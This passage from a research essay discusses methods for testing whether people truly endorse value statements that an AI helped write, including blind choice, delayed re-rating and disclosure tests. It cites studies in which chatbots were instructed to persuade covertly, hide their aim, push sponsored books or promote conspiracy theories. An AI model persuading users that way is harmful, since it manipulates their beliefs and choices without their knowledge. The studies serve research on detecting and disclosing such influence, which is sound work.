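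To get the second number, researchers can shuffle the cards and predict each person's choices from somebody else's card. *Necessary for What?* (2026) does this with survey respondents' profiles. The shuffle should prevent anyone from getting their own card back, as happened to two respondents in one of that paper's surveys when the shuffle was unrestricted. The cards should also have the same format. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) compares profiles based on people's self-ratings with profiles based on a model's ratings of them, and uses the same prompt to write both.

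A random stranger's card is an easy comparison to beat. *Less Is Personal* (2026) adds a harder one by replacing a user's records with closely matching records from other users. A values study could do something similar by predicting a participant's choices from the card of someone who discussed the same dilemma and reached a similar view.

Sorensen and colleagues give a reason to expect such a card to do well. In their data on political opinions and on offensive chatbot replies, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as writing each person their own profile. Good predictions may therefore show only that the participant belongs to a familiar type. Their dataset of moral judgments can't be used to test whether this also holds for morality, because its "raters" are values, rights and duties rather than people.

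Research on moral choices also shows that the result of a prediction test depends on the predictor. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models barely improved at predicting a person's decisions about kidney patients after seeing 20 of that person's earlier decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same examples got 82% right when people had to choose a patient, so the examples contained information that the language models didn't use. A card can also fail a prediction test because the predictor doesn't use the information in it, so researchers should try more than one predictor.

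A newer experiment, *From Weights to Words* (2026), measures prediction and endorsement in the same people. Its 450 participants judged moral dilemmas, and software inferred from their choices what mattered to them. In one condition, a language model put the three strongest inferences into words, and participants kept or removed each one. Researchers can therefore find statements that a person rejects even though they fit her choices.

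A description of a person that is easier to read does not necessarily predict their decisions better. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) compares plain narrative descriptions of people with better-organised versions based on the same survey answers. The organised versions are easier to review, but on average they predicted decisions no better, because they contain essentially the same information.

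### Two invented cards about honesty

Suppose an interview study produces a card that reads, "I care about the people close to me, and I try to be honest with them in a way that respects who they are." All 50 participants who see it say it describes them. The researchers then give the card to 20 readers, along with a new case in which a friend is about to send her first novel to publishers and asks what you think of it. The novel is bad. Nine readers think the card supports telling her so, eight think it supports encouraging her, and three say it doesn't settle the matter.

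Another card reads, "When a friend asks what I think of her work, I tell her everything, even if it ends the friendship." Of the 20 readers, 19 say it favours telling the friend. But Nadia, whose interview the card was based on, rejects it. She had described being brutally frank about a friend's paintings and losing the friend. She saw this as a fault, but the model presented it as a principle.

Other people can understand Nadia's card, and it is based on something she said. If she is still too blunt, it will also predict her behaviour better than most people's cards predict theirs. Its only failure is that it doesn't describe what she values. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose actions are easy to predict from a desire he wishes he did not have.

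Of the 50 people who accepted the vague card, some would tell the friend the truth and others would not, yet the card suits them all. Considered endorsement requires understanding what a value implies. This card implies almost nothing, so accepting it means little, though someone who thinks honesty is overrated could still have declined. Some of the 50 may have had a precise meaning in mind. Their answers to the new cases would reveal it, but they would then be endorsing their own reading, which the card does not record.

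A statement must therefore be legible for us to interpret a participant's yes, but its legibility can't be evidence that the value belongs to the participant. A skilled model can write a clear statement of any value on request. GPT-5.5 wrote the replies about Maya on request, and annotators understood them very well, although the replies did not describe any particular person's values. Similarly, participants in the study of New Year's resolutions felt little ownership of goals that were better formed than the ones people wrote for themselves.

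Rewriting cards to make them more legible may make them less accurate. The easiest way to clarify the vague card is to specify whether honesty or kindness comes first, and the model can do that without the participant's input. Each rewritten card should go through the traceability check again and then back to the participant.

### Values that are hard to put into words

One objection to the legibility test is that some sincere values can't pass it. De Ninno and colleagues argue that values are often tacit and that many remain unspoken until a person faces uncertainty or conflict. Someone may be a superb friend without being able to say how she decides when to speak and when to keep quiet. The person mentioned earlier who relies on a bodily sense of whether words are true has a value that guides her choices, but a stranger has no access to that sense. Sorensen and colleagues likewise expect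 their written profiles to work less well for values that ordinary language doesn't express.

The objection is right about the person. An illegible card is no evidence that she lacks the value, and a team that discards every such card will favour people whose values fit easily into rules. But if words can't capture the value, her agreement with the card can't show which value she holds.

Cases may work better than principles for such people. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues would have had no problem with stealing bread to feed a family, but objected to stealing it to get back at the company that made it. A reader learns more from those two verdicts than from a line about compassion and fairness. A card could include, in the participant's own words, two or three choices she has made and one she found difficult.

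Researchers can also look for a tacit value in a person's choices. If she decides new cases consistently, and someone who has seen her earlier decisions can predict the new ones better than someone who has seen a stranger's, then her choices follow a pattern that isn't on the card. If her decisions show no such pattern, there is little reason to think that she has a definite value behind the vague wording.

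## Which measures tell considered endorsement from polite agreement

A participant may accept her card because she is being polite, mistakes the text for her own view, was persuaded by the chatbot, or has weighed the value and holds it. A measure can separate these cases only if people respond to it differently in each one. The table lists the expected response in each case.

| Why she says yes | Immediate rating | Blind choice with decoys | Delayed re-endorsement | Legibility | Disclosure test |
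|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | High, because objecting feels rude | Low, because she knows the text is wrong and can reject it without offending anyone | Lower if someone else asks, because she has nobody to please | Readers' verdicts differ from hers, because the text is wrong | Lower, because she now has an excuse to object |
| Misrecognition | High, because she thinks the text describes her | Beats strangers' cards but not near misses, because she overlooked the error | Mixed, because she may come to remember the text as her view | Verdicts differ wherever the text departs from her view | Lower for the mistaken lines, because she can see where they came from |
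| Persuasion | High, because the arguments convinced her | High, because she now holds the view | Often high, because persuasion can last for weeks | Verdicts match, because she now applies the view herself | Uncertain, because she may still find the arguments good |
| Considered endorsement | Usually high, though she may dislike a phrase | High, because she knows what sets the value apart | High, unless she has a reason for changing her mind | Verdicts match if the card is well written | Mostly unchanged, because she had already weighed the content |

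Agreement among outsiders about a card depends only on the card, so it would be the same in every row. The legibility column therefore compares the outsiders' verdicts on new cases with the participant's own, which she gives without seeing the card.

Politeness is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. Someone who agreed only to finish quickly would give similar results, except that she would choose at random in the blind comparison. It is harder to detect when people mistake a view they don't hold for their own, since most of the people Hall and colleagues tested failed to notice at least one reversal of their own moral answers. A near miss, which is a statement close to the person's view but wrong, has the best chance of revealing this mistake.

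The rows for persuasion and considered endorsement are almost the same. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, persuaded participants kept their new moral judgments for two weeks, so asking them again after a delay would not have shown that they had been persuaded. Only the disclosure test has much chance of separating the two, and some persuaded people will pass it.

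### How much an answer should change the estimate

The likelihood ratio of an answer is the share of endorsers who give it divided by the share of polite agreers who give it. If the ratio is 1, the answer is worthless as evidence. Otherwise it changes the odds that a participant endorses her card:

*odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio*

Suppose 60% of participants truly endorse their cards and 40% agree politely. The odds of true endorsement are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. All numbers in this example are invented.

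| What the participant does | Endorsers who do this | Polite agreers who do this | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she endorses the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 60% |
| Says yes at once | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 64% |
| Picks her card blind | 80% | 35% | 2.29 | 77% |
| Does both, if the answers are independent | 76% | 28% | 2.71 | 80% |
| Fails to pick her card | 20% | 65% | 0.31 | 32% |

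An immediate yes is very weak evidence of considered endorsement, because most people who are only being polite also say yes. About five independent yeses would provide as much evidence as one blind choice, but asking the same question five times would not produce independent answers.

The figure of 80% for both answers together also assumes that, among both polite agreers and endorsers, those who say yes are no more likely than the rest to pick their card blind. This is doubtful, because a polite agreer who likes eloquent writing may say yes to her card because it is eloquent, and then pick it for the same reason.

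If everyone who picks her card blind has also said yes, the yes adds no information and the estimate stays at 77%. With the percentages in the table, the true figure could be from 76% to 89%, depending on how the answers overlap. Influences that push both answers in the same direction, such as a taste for good prose, move the figure towards the bottom of that range.

### When two measures agree for the wrong reason

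Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it. Part of a person's score comes from the method. For example, a rating may be high because the rater is habitually generous. Two tests that use the same method can therefore agree even if neither measures the trait.

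A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with measures of the same trait that use different methods. It has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. To check both, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy in particular.

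Ratings of values cards could fail in the same way. If people who rate their own card highly also tend to rate a stranger's card highly, but are no better than others at picking their own card blind, the ratings mostly measure generosity. Researchers can check this by correlating people's ratings of their own card with their ratings of the decoys and with how much they liked the chatbot.

Campbell and Fiske treat independence between methods as a matter of degree, with agreement showing reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different. By this standard, showing a participant the same card on the same scale two weeks later mostly tests reliability. The evidence is much stronger if she picks her card blind and also decides new cases the way the card's readers expect. A taste for eloquent writing could affect her choice of card, but not her verdicts on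 cases she judges without seeing the card.

Later researchers have fitted elaborate statistical models to such data. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to reach a solution, and researchers disagree on how to specify them. A table of correlations is probably enough for a values study with three or four measures.

### What to tell participants in a disclosure test

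A disclosure test should give participants new information, and labeling the text as AI-written rarely does. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Labels naming an AI or a human author did not significantly change this effect, although 94.6% of the people who saw the labels believed them.

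In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure beforehand, and by 13.1 points among those who saw an AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI.

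These participants read the instructions before the conversation and could resist the arguments as they heard them. Someone who learns of the instructions afterwards has to reconsider a view she has already formed, which may be harder.

General warnings also seem to do little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases. Just over half of the reasons they gave were that the AI's version better reflected their opinion. But the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme to readers who did not know which paragraphs those were, and most writers said they would not want that change.

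The researchers then repeated the exercise with 669 new writers and gave some of them warnings, such as that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. The writers may have accepted some distortion in return for clearer prose, or assumed that the warning did not apply to their paragraph. A disclosure about each writer's own text would make that assumption less likely.

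For a values card, the disclosure should therefore include the chatbot's instructions and the origin of each line. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card would learn, for example, that the line about loyalty and blessing came from the model.

Researchers need good records to write such a disclosure. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that flags a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation. They first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs, so they used the chatbot's own plan for each reply instead. A values team should likewise save its prompts and drafts, and trace each line to the transcript before telling a participant where it came from.

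### What people do when researchers ask again

Few experiments have told people how an AI influenced them and then measured the same choice or belief again. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did this with 2,012 readers of e-books. Participants picked a book using a search engine or a chatbot, and the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to promote these books, 61.2% of its users picked one, compared with 22.4% of search engine users.

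Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. They made this choice again after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. About a third of participants had kept their books at first, so a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds after learning about the persuasion.

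Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices, but these figures include people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider. Disclosure may therefore have had a larger effect on those the chatbot had steered. A book can also be worth reading however someone came to choose it. The result shows that people can stand by most of their choices after disclosure, even when persuasion helped produce them, but it does not indicate how often they would stand by values.

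Other studies measured something slightly different:

- Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. When participants learned of the aim, they rated the advice lower, whether or not they had seen warnings during the conversation. The researchers did not ask about the belief itself again, so it is unclear whether anyone gave it up.
- Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. It then fell to about 6 points below its starting level after participants learned of the deception and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. The rebuttal may have done most of the work.
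- In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, two experiments with 2,582 people, biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers towards the assistant's position. Neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards reduced the shift.

These mixed results fit an older finding about beliefs that outlast their evidence. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. The researchers told participants that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, and later revealed that the feedback had been random. Many participants still saw themselves as good or bad at the task. These mistaken self-perceptions generally disappeared when the researchers explained how such impressions persist.

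A values disclosure could similarly explain that people who accept a description of themselves tend to find reasons for it, and may keep those reasons after learning that the description was wrong. But it should not argue against the value, because the researchers may then only be measuring whether participants were persuaded a second time.

Researchers should ask about the card immediately before the disclosure as well as after it, so that they do not mistake ordinary drift in people's answers over two weeks for an effect of the disclosure. Asking a third time a few days later would show whether people had reacted in a moment of irritation or had needed time to reconsider.

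Many studies already reveal their purpose at the end for ethical reasons. Rahman and colleagues, for example, told participants after the final measurement that they had been measuring shifts in values, and let them withdraw their data. Asking about values again after this debriefing would have shown whether the disclosure changed participants' answers.

### Two objections to the disclosure test

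One objection is that people may reject a card because they dislike learning how much of it a machine wrote. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants found advice less empathic and less reliable when the label listed an AI as the author, whether or not it also listed a human. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports a similar drop in the perceived emotional empathy of advice. The effects were small, at 0.21 to 0.28 of a standard deviation, but they could still lead some participants to reject cards that describe them well.

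Researchers could try to measure this reaction directly. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated texts, read that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of each, and rated them again. The researchers simulated the percentages, which let them study the effect of disclosure separately from how each text was really written. Misleading participants this way may be acceptable when the text is an email to a friend, but it is more troubling when the text describes the participant's own values.

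A more honest solution is to ask about each line. Someone who distrusts the machine will tend to withdraw the whole card, including lines based on her own words. Someone who is weighing the content should mostly withdraw lines that the model added. The score to report is

*disclosure effect = share of added lines withdrawn − share of her own lines withdrawn*

The withdrawal rates for the added lines and for the participant's own lines should count only lines that she had accepted just before the disclosure. If she withdraws 40% of the added lines and 35% of her own, she is probably reacting mostly to the machine or to being asked again.

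The other objection is that someone the chatbot persuaded may pass the test because she still finds its arguments good. On Christman's account, the view may then be her own, so passing her is not necessarily an error.

But a team that wants a record of what people valued before the interview would still be misled. No measure taken afterwards can fully solve this, because a view the participant adopted during the interview may now be as much hers as any other. The team needs something from before the interview, such as her verdicts on a few cases, to compare with the card.

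### A study that combines the measures

No published study appears to have combined a blind choice, a delayed follow-up and a disclosure test for value statements. Chi and colleagues compared self-written and model-written goals over two weeks but used no decoys. *AI and My Values* included a blind comparison but no delayed repeat. Lyu and colleagues repeated their measurement after a delay, also without decoys. The book study asked participants again after disclosure, but within the same session.

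One feasible study would combine their designs:

1. Before the interview, participants decide several cases in which values conflict.
2. A chatbot asks everyone the same questions. A random half of participants then write their own statements, using a template with the same parts as a values card. The others receive a model's draft, which they can edit.
3. Participants rate each line on a plain form from a different interviewer, who does not know which group they are in.
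4. Over the next two weeks, the researchers write a near miss for every statement and find a stranger's statement on the same subject. A model rewrites all of them in one style, and checkers confirm that the meaning has survived. Outsiders then use each participant's statement to decide new cases.
5. After two weeks, participants decide those new cases without seeing any statement. They then choose between their own statement, the near miss, the stranger's statement and "none of these".
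6. Participants see their original statement again and say which lines they accept. They then learn where each line came from and answer again. This step comes last because people cannot forget what they have learned.

Both groups need the same interview because reflecting on the questions may itself have an effect. Chi and colleagues describe an experiment by Schimpf and colleagues in which people with an AI coach made more progress on career goals over two weeks than people with no support, but did no better than people given a written questionnaire that prompted the same reflection.

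Some statements will be vague. The researchers could identify them using the 85% recovery threshold that Park and colleagues set for their advisors' replies, but they should keep participants with vague statements in the main comparison. If model-drafted statements are clearer, dropping the vague ones would remove more people from the group that wrote its own.

The people who wrote their own statements provide a benchmark. If they pick their statements about as often as the others pick the model's drafts, and both groups do much better than chance, the drafting has probably done little harm. If people with drafts give equally high ratings at first but pick the near miss much more often later, many of the high ratings probably came from politeness or careless reading. The disclosure step is also a check for those who wrote their own statements. They learn only how the chatbot chose its questions,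 so any lines they withdraw show how often people change their answers because someone asks again.

The same study could replace the invented percentages in the likelihood-ratio example with estimates. Self-written statements can stand in for values that people endorse, and strangers' statements for values they don't. If participants also rate the stranger's statement, the researchers can count how often each kind of statement is rated highly, chosen blind, or both. They then don't have to assume that the two answers are independent. The stand-ins are imperfect because some people write slogans and some share a stranger's values. Both errors would make the measures look less informative than they are.

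### How many participants it needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 80% of people who wrote their own statements pick them blind, and the researchers want to know if the figure for model drafts is as low as 65%. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people in each group is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 136*

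The study therefore needs 272 people to complete the second session. If 70.6% return, as in the study of New Year's goals, the researchers would need to recruit about 386. Chi and colleagues recruited 470, so a study of this size is feasible. Detecting a difference of 10 points, between 80% and 70%, would require 291 people in each group to complete the second session, or about 825 recruits at the same return rate.

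The disclosure test can use the same sample because each participant serves as her own comparison. Suppose each person with a model draft answers about one added line and one line based on her own words. If 25% withdraw only the added line and 10% withdraw only the line based on their own words, about 120 people are enough to detect the difference. The group already has 136 people, but those whose drafts contain no added lines cannot be included.
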